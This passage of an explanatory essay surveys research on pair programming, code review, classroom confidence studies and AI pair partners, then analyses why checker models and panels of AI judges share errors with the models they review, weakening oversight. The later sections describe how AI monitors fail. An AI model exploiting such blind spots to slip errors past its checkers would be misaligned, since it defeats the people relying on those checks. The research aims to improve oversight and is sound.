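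Müller's two experiments come closest to the choice facing someone who designs a two-model system, which is whether to have the second partner present throughout or bring them in once there is a draft. In 2002 and 2003, 38 computer science students in Karlsruhe, who averaged nearly seven years of programming experience, worked on two problems. They had to find where an arbitrary cubic polynomial equals zero, which requires careful handling of rounding errors, and solve a sliding puzzle within a given number of moves. The students did one task in pairs and the other under the review procedure.

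Under that procedure, the author wrote the program alone and could compile it but not run it. Müller then printed the code and gave it to an anonymous reviewer with a checklist. The reviewer had to mark errors and ignore poor design, breaches of coding style and ideas for a better solution. This is much narrower than a navigator's job and leaves out the foreman's half of it. The author ran and tested the program only after getting the printout back with short descriptions of the errors, whereas the pairs could run theirs from the beginning.

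People decide they are finished at different points, so Müller required participants to pass at least 95 of 100 test cases before they could stop. If they failed, they saw the output of the failed tests, fixed the program and tried again. Müller later measured correctness with 700,000 tests for the polynomial and 15,000 for the puzzle.

| Average | Pairs | One author plus review |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases passed before the gate | 54.8% | 42.4% |
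| Working time before the gate | 440 minutes | 389 minutes |
| Test cases passed at the end | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Total working time | 547 minutes | 512 minutes |

Before the gate, the pairs' programs were better and took 13% more working time, summed over everyone involved, including the reviewer. By the end, correctness was practically equal and the pairs had worked 7% longer in total. None of these differences was statistically significant. In *Should we use Programmer Pairs or Single Developers for the next Project?*, Müller concludes that a 7% difference is too small to notice in practice.

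The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that pairs and solo programmers needed equal effort, however. Effort varied so widely that, going by the averages and standard deviations, pairs could plausibly need anywhere from about 20% less to about 34% more. Müller calculates that the experiments had roughly a 70% chance of detecting a large effect and only a 34% chance of detecting a medium one. All 19 pairs finished, but three students in the first experiment never finished their solo task, and leaving them out makes solo work look like less effort than it was. On the other hand, the students had signed up for a course on Extreme Programming, so they probably liked pairing and may have worked harder at it.

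The clearest difference was in elapsed time. A pair that uses 547 minutes of combined working time finishes in about four and a half hours. An author and a reviewer who take turns need about eight and a half hours, plus any time spent waiting for the reviewer.

The reviewers may not deserve the credit for how well the solo programmers did. The average review lasted 63 minutes and covered 124 lines. *Are Reviews an Alternative to Pair Programming?* (Müller, 2004), which covers only the first experiment, reports that students said in questionnaires that they got little feedback from the reviews. Müller suggests that the programmers took more care because they knew someone would read their code. One student reported trying to make the program easier to understand for that reason. If so, much of the benefit came before the reviewer had read any code. There is no strong reason to expect the same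 of a producer model, but an experimenter could easily test it by telling the producer that a reviewer will read its code, never running the review, and checking whether the drafts improve.

The tests made a bigger difference than either arrangement. Between the first attempt at the gate and the last, the share of test cases passed rose by 42 percentage points for the pairs and 55 for the solo authors, whereas the gap between the two groups had been only 12 points. The rework took between a fifth and a quarter of the total working time. A single mistake in a short program can fail thousands of test cases, so these percentages exaggerate the number of errors. But the students clearly learned a great deal from failed tests that they had not learned from a partner or a reviewer.

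### Pairing against formal inspection

A formal inspection, of the kind Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s, is more involved than a review with a printout and a checklist. Several people study the code or design beforehand and then meet to record its defects. Phongpaibul and Boehm compared this with pairing. In their classroom experiments, the pairs needed less working time on average and produced work of the same or higher quality. In an experiment in industry, the pairs needed slightly more time and had about 40% fewer major defects. Most such comparisons are small, and this industrial result comes from a single experiment in Thailand. The two researchers thought culture might affect the outcome, so they ran another experiment with graduate students in California.

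Müller also cites a study by Tomayko in which a team using Extreme Programming had 9.6 defects per thousand lines of code, against 19.7 for a team using a more formal process. As Müller points out, the teams differed in far more than whether they paired or inspected, so the lower defect rate can't be attributed to pairing alone.

Vanhanen and Lassenius gave the same 400-hour project to three teams that paired and two that didn't. The pairs wrote code with fewer defects, but they tested the complete system less carefully and delivered a product with more defects. They may have relied too heavily on their partners' review of the code. With only five teams, one careless team could have produced this result. Still, an extra check can let more errors through if people respond to it by dropping a better one, and Trębacz and colleagues worry that a clean review from a model could have this effect.

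### The missing catch rate

Studies of checker models usually report how many errors the checker found, but almost all these experiments measure finished programs, which don't give a catch rate for human navigators. In Utah, the pairs' programs failed 56% fewer test cases than the individuals' did, but that isn't the share of errors that navigators caught. Some errors never occurred because the partners had discussed the problem first, and drivers corrected some of their own. Pairs may also have tested for longer. Müller measured the programs and the time spent, which also doesn't show what share of the errors the reviewers found.

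The closest thing to a direct count is an experiment from Vienna, described in *Improving Agile Practices with Integrated Quality Assurance Methods* (Winkler, 2008). It used 60 errors planted in the design documents and source code of a taxi management system. Experts classed 29 of the errors as critical, 24 as important and 7 as less important. Fifteen graduate students inspected the material individually, following a list of use cases (descriptions of what a user wants to do) that experts had ranked by importance. Another 26 worked in 13 pairs, extending the program and reporting the errors they came across.

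The pairs found a significantly larger share of the critical and important errors in the source code than the individual inspectors did. They still found more when Winkler combined the inspectors' results into teams of two, so extra people alone didn't explain the advantage. The difference was not significant for the design documents. Building on code may expose its faults better than reading it does. If so, a checker would find more errors by extending the producer's program or writing tests for it than by only reading it.

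These weren't ordinary pairs, though. Winkler thought the review in normal pair programming was too vague to trace or repeat, so the observers received the same kind of inspection guidelines as the inspectors. The pairs also used more working time, partly because they were writing code as well. The errors were already in the material when the pairs received it, so they were finding other people's mistakes, whereas a navigator has to notice a mistake while a partner is making it.

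The student pairs who debugged the grade spreadsheet fixed 57% of the planted errors overall. This figure covers both partners together and counts only repairs, not errors that a pair noticed but failed to fix.

Measuring a navigator's own catch rate would take a different kind of experiment. The driver could be an actor who makes 20 rehearsed mistakes at set points in a session, some typing slips and others misreadings of what the customer wants. The researchers would count how many mistakes the navigator pointed out, how long each one took to catch, and how often the navigator objected to correct code. They could then show a checker model the same code, once line by line and once as a finished draft.

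## Classroom and survey studies: confidence and self-efficacy

A navigator who catches no errors may still help if both partners finish the session feeling more prepared to attempt the next program. Much of the research on this comes from classrooms, where teachers hope pairing will keep beginners from giving up. Students often feel more confident in programs they wrote with a partner, but a large randomized trial found no gain in their confidence with computer science itself.

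### What self-efficacy is

The psychologist Albert Bandura, who introduced the term self-efficacy in the 1970s, argued that people's belief in their own ability affects which tasks they take on, how hard they try and how long they continue after a setback. A student who expects to fix a broken program will try another approach, and so gets more practice than one who gives up at the first error message.

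Bandura thought self-efficacy comes mainly from having succeeded before, and also from watching similar people succeed, from encouragement, and from feeling calm rather than anxious. Pairing could provide all of these. But a student who thinks the partner did the hard part has less reason to expect to succeed alone.

Students with low self-efficacy drop out more often, but low self-efficacy may not be the cause, since struggling students have good reason to expect failure.

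Researchers measure self-efficacy with questionnaires. *Computer Science Attitude Survey* (Wiebe, 2003) uses statements such as "I think I could handle more difficult programming problems", which students rate on a five-point scale from strongly agree to strongly disagree. *Revisiting Self-Efficacy in Introductory Programming* (Steinhorst, Petersen and Vahrenhold) reports that a scale by Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck was the standard instrument in introductory courses for many years. The scale's 32 items cover simple programming tasks, complex programming tasks, self-regulation, and independence and persistence (Danielsiek, 2017). After a term of pairing, a student might score higher on simple tasks and lower on independence, and a single total would hide both changes.

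Some studies of pairing measure only students' confidence in the program they have just handed in. This confidence can rise without any change in self-efficacy, because it concerns a single piece of work, partly done by someone else.

### A large gain in one course and none in a trial

*Pair Programming Improves Retention, Confidence* (McDowell, Werner and colleagues, 2006) reports data on 554 students who took an introductory course at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2000 and 2001. Students in three sections did their programming assignments in pairs, and students in a fourth worked alone. With each assignment, students rated their confidence in the solution from 0 to 100.

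| | Pairs | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in solutions, all students | 89.4 | 71.2 |
| Confidence in solutions, women | 86.8 | 63.0 |
| Confidence in solutions, men | 90.3 | 74.6 |
| Score on programming assignments | 86.6% | 68.1% |
| Score on final exam | 75.2% | 74.4% |
| Stayed until the final exam | 90.8% | 80.4% |
| Passed the next course at first attempt, of those who took it | 65.5% | 40.0% |

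The pairs' extra confidence in their programs seems justified, because those programs scored higher by almost the same amount. In both groups, average confidence was about three points above the average score. But the groups did almost equally well on the final exam, which everyone took alone, so the exam gives no sign that pairing had made the average student who stayed a better programmer.

Exam scores may understate how much students learned from pairing, since pairing seems to have kept more students in the course, perhaps including weaker ones. About 72% of the students who started in pairs passed, compared with 63% of those who worked alone. Williams and Kessler had suggested that students stay for their partner's sake. McDowell and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the students who stayed passed at nearly the same rate in both groups. The students who had paired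 did better in the next course, where everyone had to program alone.

However, the researchers didn't randomly assign these students to work in pairs or alone. The section that worked alone took the course in spring, and students who start then may differ from those who start in autumn. The researchers also let 17 students in the paired sections work alone, for reasons such as heavy work schedules and long journeys, and counted them with the solo group. Those students might have been more likely to drop out anyway. The two groups also had different assignments. When the researchers later gave a paired section the solo group's assignments, the pairs still wrote better programs, but by a smaller margin.

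A trial at a large Midwestern university avoided most of these problems. Bowman, Jarratt and colleagues (2020), in *Pair Programming in Perspective*, randomly assigned 96 lab sections to pair or individual programming and followed 1,530 students. Each teaching assistant led at least one section of each kind, so a good assistant couldn't skew the results toward one method. Pairing lowered course grades by 0.13 points on a scale that runs to 4.33. It also made students 5.2 percentage points less likely to be computer science majors later. Of 39 tests on later courses, only two were statistically significant, about what chance would produce.

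The harm appeared mainly among White students whose partners had either little or a lot of programming experience. This result comes from one subgroup at one university, and there is no obvious reason to expect it elsewhere.

In a second article, *The Impact of Pair Programming on College Students' Interest, Perceptions, and Achievement*, Bowman, Jarratt and colleagues (2021) studied 1,198 students in 96 lab sections. They found that pairing had no significant effect on students' confidence, comfort or anxiety with computer science, or on their interest in it. The effect on course performance was not significant either, so the small fall in grades may not be reliable. Students who had favourable scores at the start did worse with pairing.

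The trial is better evidence about cause and effect, but it tested a weaker form of pairing. In Santa Cruz, students named the partners they wanted, usually kept one for the whole term, and did most of their assignments together outside class. Students in the trial worked with randomly chosen partners for 50 minutes a week and changed partners about every five weeks. Pairing may affect confidence only when partners spend more time together or are more compatible. The questions also differed, since the Santa Cruz students rated a particular program and the students in the trial rated their confidence with the subject.

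Pooled results are also mixed. *A meta-analysis of pair-programming in computer programming courses* (Umapathy and Ritzhaupt, 2017) combined 28 results from 18 manuscripts, covering 3,308 students. It found that pairing helped with programming assignments, exams and pass rates, but found no benefit on measures of students' feelings and attitudes.

Pairing may improve both skill and confidence for some students. *The case for pair programming in the computer science classroom* (2011) describes a controlled study that tested each student alone under exam conditions. Pairing improved the individual skills of students with lower scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test. Students who paired were also more confident in their work and more likely to complete the course. The benefit for weaker students resembles the result of the coffee-machine experiment, in which juniors gained most.

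Vandenberg, Rachmatullah and colleagues studied younger children in *The Relationship of CS Attitudes, Perceptions of Collaboration, and Pair Programming Strategies*. They found no change in 44 fifth-graders' scores on an attitude survey that covers self-efficacy, but the children had only four lessons. Pairs with two linked computers and assigned roles learned more than pairs who shared one computer or had no roles. Only one class used each arrangement, however, so differences between the classes may explain the result.

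### Whether the driver or the navigator gains

If self-efficacy comes mainly from one's own successes, the driver might gain more than the navigator, but few studies of pairing separate the two roles. *How Pair Programming Affects Student Motivation and Learning* (2025) reports that students were more motivated in either role than when programming alone. *Does Programming with a Partner Make Learning Easier?* appears to describe the same experiment. Thirty-five students took part in four sessions. Every ten minutes they stopped to fill in a seven-item questionnaire, and the pairs then swapped roles.

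The analysis used 612 of these questionnaires, or about 17 per student. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so these are much weaker evidence than questionnaires from 612 different people would be. The questionnaire also measured intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the task for its own sake. A navigator may enjoy watching a program take shape without feeling more able to write one.

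Swapping roles matters because some students would otherwise do very little. *Pair Programming as a Team Based Learning Activity* (Faja, 2011) cites a course in which some pairs would never have changed drivers without encouragement. Faja also warns of social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. A student who spends the term watching may hand in excellent programs but have little evidence that they can write one.

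### Feeling surer without being right

Discussion can raise confidence even when it doesn't improve decisions. Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, had people talk to others before making a final decision alone. When people predicted sports results, talking made them more confident but no more accurate, and no better at telling their good predictions from their bad ones. In other tasks, people whose discussion partners all disagreed with them often kept their choice and were no less confident in it.

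Heath and Gonzalez suggest that people build a case for their choice when they explain it to others, and then find their own case convincing. In their third study, people became more confident after building a case without talking to anyone. This complicates the advice that drivers should think aloud, because explaining a piece of code may help them notice a mistake but may also make them more attached to it.

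Confidence can also make a pair less willing to listen. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes an experiment by Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller with 252 people. Participants estimated nine quantities about US geography, population and commerce, either alone or in pairs, then saw other people's estimates and could revise their own. Each round carried a $30 bonus, minus $1 for each percentage point of error.

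The pairs were more confident than the individuals and gave less weight to the outside estimates. Their initial estimates were marginally more accurate, but this advantage disappeared after the revisions. The pairs would have been significantly more accurate if they had given the outside estimates more weight.

Programmers can test their code by running it, but Minson and Mueller's participants had no way to test their estimates. That may explain why confidence and quality rose together in Santa Cruz, and why Balijepally and colleagues found no sign of overconfidence in their pairs. Overconfidence is a greater danger on questions that tests don't settle, such as whether the customer wanted refunds left out of the average. A pair that has agreed on an answer may dismiss a later reviewer who doubts it.

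### When one partner is an AI

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Will Your Next Pair Programming Partner Be Human?*, followed 39 students through a web development course in the autumn of 2024. The students did two assignments with human partners, two with human partners plus AI tools, and two with AI tools alone. The tools included Copilot and ChatGPT.

| Arrangement | Median assignment score |
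|---|---|
| Human partners and AI tools | 60 |
| Human partners only | 47.14 |
| One student and AI tools | 33.33 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant. Both groups had AI tools, so the result is evidence that a human partner helps when AI is available. Human pairs with AI also had better scores than human pairs without it, but that difference wasn't significant, so it doesn't show that adding AI to a pair helps.

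Over the term, students came to rate the tools more highly as programmers and as sources of good answers, but they did not become noticeably more convinced that the tools helped them develop their own skills. One student, who had struggled in a pair of beginners, pleaded for such pairs to have AI help. Another became so confused by invented answers that they switched Copilot off and never finished the assignment. Lyu and colleagues didn't measure self-efficacy, and their final exam asked for opinions about pairing instead of testing unaided programming. The study therefore can't show whether students became better programmers or felt more able to work alone.

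A larger study found more benefit from an AI partner. *The impact of AI-assisted pair programming on student motivation, programming anxiety* (2025) compared AI partners, human partners and solo work among 234 students on a Java course. Students with an AI partner were less anxious than those working alone and more motivated, by 0.35 standard deviations. They did about as well as students with human partners on both measures, and scored higher than both other groups on programming tasks. Human pairs reported the strongest sense of collaboration and of another person's presence.

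If Bandura is right about where self-efficacy comes from, lower anxiety might raise it. Higher scores with an AI partner are harder to interpret, because they don't measure what the students could do afterward without the partner. Curiously, results did not differ significantly between GPT-3.5 Turbo, used in 2023, and the stronger Claude 3 Opus, used in 2024. Perhaps the tasks were easy enough for either model, or perhaps much of the benefit came from having somewhere to ask questions.

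Students also disagree about how much of the success is theirs. In *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (2025), one student finds it satisfying to feel that "you did something on your own, but you have the help of AI." Another likes feeling that they accomplished something complicated alone. If students treat the AI as a tool, they may count its successes as their own and become more confident than their unaided skill justifies.

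Much of the recent work has replaced one human partner with an AI. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) argues for adding the AI to a human pair instead, so that students keep the social support of a partner. In a review of research on AI pair programming, Smith (2026) likewise wants to keep the possible cognitive advantages while limiting social harms. To measure the effect on skill, an experimenter would need to test students without help before and after the course, and ask them beforehand how well they expected to do. Comparing their expectations with their scores would show whether the AI had made them more able or only more confident.

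### What a model has instead of self-efficacy

The classroom argument for pairing is that it builds students' confidence over a term, as they carry the memory of one success into the next assignment. This argument doesn't carry over to models. An ordinary session leaves a model's weights unchanged, so a model without lasting memory starts the next session from the same point. Some systems save notes between sessions, but a note saying that the last task went well is only more text for the model to read.

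Within a session, a model's nearest counterparts to human confidence and self-efficacy are its confidence in an answer and its readiness to change that answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured both in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. It answered 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities and then received advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with its answer, disagreed with it or contained no answer. The prompt also stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could control the advice exactly.

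They calculated confidence from the scores the model assigns internally to each possible answer:

confidence in answer i = exp(xᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / τ)

Here xᵢ is the score for answer i, and the sum covers all the options. The researchers set τ to 3.3, the value that made confidence match accuracy most closely. Because they read confidence from these scores, they could measure it without leaving the first answer in the conversation. They then either showed the model its first answer or hid it. Experiments on people can't hide the first answer this way, since people remember what they said.

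When the advice contradicted the model's first answer, the model changed its answer 85% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence when the advice contained no information. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model. This supports Anthropic's recommendation to review code in a fresh session, and it suggests that a draft's stated author matters as well as its content.

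The model was given the very easy task of choosing the even number from two, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with a wrong one. It switched away from the wrong answer about three-quarters of the time, compared with 9% when they showed its real answer, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw.

Disagreement also had too much influence. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answer B, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses A. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

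P(B is correct) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The model should become less confident but keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as the rule requires. In this example, its confidence would fall from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch answers. When the advice agreed with its answer, the change was only about 10% too large.

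Even when an adviser was no better than a coin toss (right 50% of the time on questions with two options), the model changed its answer more often than not when the adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

A producer that sees its own draft can thus make two opposing errors: trusting the draft too much and reacting too strongly to criticism. In this experiment, the errors partly cancelled out. When the model could see its answer and the advice opposed it, its final confidence was on average only about nine percentage points too high. Telling a producer that someone else wrote the draft might remove the first error but leave the second, which could lead it to spoil correct drafts when the criticism is wrong.

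Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may make models too deferential. But that alone wouldn't explain why agreement had so much less influence than disagreement, or why models stuck to answers they could see. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

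Code review also differs from this task because a checker gives reasons and a producer can often run a test. The calculation also treats the adviser as an independent source, although according to the prompt it had the same training data. When an adviser that tends to make the same mistakes agrees, its agreement deserves less weight than its accuracy alone would justify.

### Whether approval makes people check less

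When one model writes a draft and another approves it, the approval is evidence that the draft is correct. In the earlier example of 100 functions, 30% of all the drafts were wrong, compared with 16% of those the checker approved (12 of 75). A person relying on the two models can therefore reasonably read an approved function somewhat less suspiciously than an unreviewed one, but may relax more than this difference justifies.

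None of the studies above measured whether a second model's approval makes people check less. Minson and Mueller's pairs came to underuse outside advice, but they had taken part in the discussion, whereas a developer only reads the checker's verdict. In Vanhanen and Lassenius's experiment, teams wrote cleaner code in pairs and then tested the whole system less carefully. This is a closer parallel, but there were only three such teams.

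A direct experiment would give developers the same drafts, containing planted errors, with and without a checker model's approval. The researchers could tell some developers how often the checker misses errors, to see whether that keeps them alert. They would record how long each developer read, whether they ran the tests, and how many errors they found.

Even a useful checker can leave the final number of errors unchanged if the developer skips the functions it approves. Suppose 100 functions contain 30 errors, and a developer reading them all alone would find 60% of the errors, leaving 12. The checker reports 18 errors, which the developer fixes. If the developer then reads the approved functions as carefully as before, and the 12 errors left are no harder to spot, about five will remain. Skipping the approved functions saves a lot of reading but leaves all 12 errors, the same number as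 without the checker.

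## Shared errors: the arithmetic and the measurements

In that last example, the producer made 30 errors in 100 functions and the checker missed 12 of them, which is an escape rate of 12%. Anyone choosing a producer and a checker would like to predict this rate before combining them. Testing the models separately and multiplying the producer's error rate by the checker's miss rate gives too low an estimate if the tasks that are hard for the producer also tend to be hard for the checker, and most measurements suggest that they do.

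### The escape rate

For a task x, let θ(x) be the probability that the producer makes an error, and μ(x) the probability that the checker misses the error if there is one. The probability that an error escapes on that task is θ(x)μ(x), and the escape rate is the average of this product over all tasks, written E[θμ]. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high on the same tasks:

Cov(θ, μ) = E[(θ − E[θ])(μ − E[μ])] = E[θμ] − E[θ]E[μ]

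Rearranging gives:

escape rate = E[θ]E[μ] + Cov(θ, μ)

Multiplying the two average rates gives the right answer only when the covariance is zero. Suppose 80% of the tasks are ordinary and 20% are hard:

| | Ordinary tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer makes an error | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Checker misses an error, if there is one | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| Error escapes | 2% | 42% | 10% |

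An error escapes in 10% of tasks. Multiplying the two rates gives 20% × 30% = 6%, and the covariance adds the other four percentage points. Hard tasks make up a fifth of the work but 84% of the escapes.

The example also shows how a test with planted errors can overstate the share of errors a checker catches. If someone plants one error in every task, the checker will catch 70% of them. But the producer's own errors are mostly on hard tasks, where the checker catches only half of them.

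Running the checker a second time lowers the escape rate only from 10% to 6.2%, if the second run is as good as the first and the two differ just by chance. The errors the first run misses are mostly on hard tasks, so the second run misses 62% of them too.

A checker with different strengths would catch more of the producer's errors. If it missed 32.5% of errors on ordinary tasks but only 20% on hard ones, its average miss rate would also be 30%, but only 5% of tasks would end in an escaped error, fewer than multiplication predicts. So a checker's average score is a poor guide to how useful it will be with a particular producer.

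This arithmetic comes from research on N-version programming, a method for safety-critical software in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs decides each output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, defined θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. The probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail is then:

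E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Programmers who never communicate will therefore still fail together more often than they would by chance, because some inputs are harder than others.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, so each team has its own difficulty function. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one team are easy for the other. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to searching for faults in a single program. They proved that using one procedure twice never does better than independence would predict, and normally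 does worse, whereas using two different procedures can do better. The escape rate formula closely resembles theirs, but uses the producer's chance of making an error in place of one procedure's chance of missing a fault.

### Programs written separately

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on human programmers in an experiment published in full in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to examine radar points, evaluate 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it.

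The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others recognized only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Programs from different universities shared failures, and the most experienced real-time programmer's program shared several faults with others.

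About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offer two kinds of explanation. Programmers may really make many of the same mistakes, or compilers and tests may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If testing has this effect, a checker that sees code only after it passes the tests will face a higher proportion of errors that it is also likely to miss.

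Advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original article covers one small program and concludes only that redundancy may help less than the independence model predicts.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents. It combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected by chance. One very faulty program, which failed more than 10,000 times, accounts for most of the coincidences expected by chance, which makes the ratio look milder than the human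 one. Within each language, programs had between 17 and 155 times as many shared failures as expected.

The most common fault was in the test for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents' programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be far larger than necessary and is enormous when the points lie almost in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

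Letting three programs vote still helped, reducing average failures per million inputs from 387 to 131 in the experiment by Ron and colleagues. Voting mainly protected against the occasional terrible program, which two good ones could outvote, but it didn't help when two of the three had computed the wrong circle.

These experiments compare one author with another, so they measure overlap in θ, but they don't measure μ because nobody reviewed anyone else's program. Someone who would have drawn the wrong circle may still notice the mistake in another person's code, especially after trying an example.

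### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong options, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, models agreed on 42% of their shared errors, compared with the 13% expected at random.

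Models from the same company agreed more often, by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on the smaller one. So did models with the same basic architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from Writer, which has no publicly known connection to the Google model, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

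Comparing shared errors with random choice, however, can make models look more alike than they are. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting, so people who err would also tend to choose the same ones. This could also affect the link between accuracy and shared errors. Strong models answer the easy questions correctly, so the questions they miss may be those with the most tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. They could then agree more on their errors without having become more alike.

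Whatever its cause, this agreement limits how many errors voting can correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote among the models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

How these percentages apply to a producer and checker depends on how the checker works. The checker might answer the question itself, without seeing the producer's answer, and raise an alarm if the two answers differ. The rate of undetected errors then depends on how often both models are wrong and how often their wrong answers match. Suppose the models are both wrong on 10% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those. Then 6% of all questions end in an undetected error. On another 4%, both models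 are wrong but their answers differ, so the checker raises an alarm.

Most checkers read the draft instead, so the errors a model makes when writing are a weaker guide to the errors it will miss when checking. A model might forget customers with no orders when it writes the shop's order-averaging function, yet notice the division by zero when it reads someone else's version. It might also write a correct function and still approve a faulty one that looks plausible. Code can be wrong in far more ways than the answer to a question with three wrong options, so two faulty programs are less likely to match by chance. A study that compares what two reviewers report about the same code measures their overlap more directly.

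Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity across all the questions, not only the ones that both models got wrong. They start from an existing measure called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will agree on 82% of questions, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Error consistency corrects for this chance agreement, which would otherwise make any two accurate models look similar. If the two models actually agree on 90% of questions, their error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

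The researchers' own measure, CAPA, has the same form but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. If one model gives option A a 51% chance and another gives it 49%, their top choices may differ, but CAPA still treats the models as similar because they are nearly identical. By this measure too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

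If the trend continues, the strongest available checker for a strong producer could be one of the most likely to share its errors. It might still be the best choice, because a stronger checker misses fewer errors overall, and a fall in E[μ] can outweigh a rise in the covariance.

### What extra judges add

A panel of checkers is another way to use models' differences. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Across all pairs of models, the average correlation between the two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they erred on exactly the same items.

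A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. For nine judges, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent.

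If two judges each err on a proportion p of the items, and their errors have correlation φ, both err on a proportion p² + φp(1 − p). With p at one third and the same correlation as above, 0.39, both would be wrong on about 20% of items, compared with 11% if their errors were independent.

To test whether the difficulty of some sentence pairs explains this, Kohli grouped the pairs by how much the 100 people had disagreed about them. Differences between the groups explained only 7% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. The models apparently get certain pairs wrong for reasons that have little to do with what makes a pair hard for people. Panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three sets of sentences, so human errors also correlate, but less.

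The correct answers to some of these items were debatable, since with three options the most common answer can win with only 40 of 100 people choosing it. Some of the models' shared "errors" may be stricter readings of the sentences. The models called too many pairs contradictory, which accounted for about half the wrong labels on the items all nine models got wrong. Labelling sentences also differs from reviewing a program, where a judge can trace what the code does. Still, Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes when the models had to choose the better of two answers.

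*SynthAVE* (2026) applied Kohli's formula to 21 combinations of models and instructions that checked product data for online shops. The 21 combinations counted as only about 2.6 effective votes, but this panel did outperform every individual judge. A panel with few effective votes can still be useful if no judge is much better than the others.

### Whether to use a different company's model

In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. This supports cross-model review, although errors correlated at 0.34 are still far from independent. Changing less than the model family may reduce the correlation very little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges trained in the same way from one base model, differing only in the random starting point of training. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to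 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

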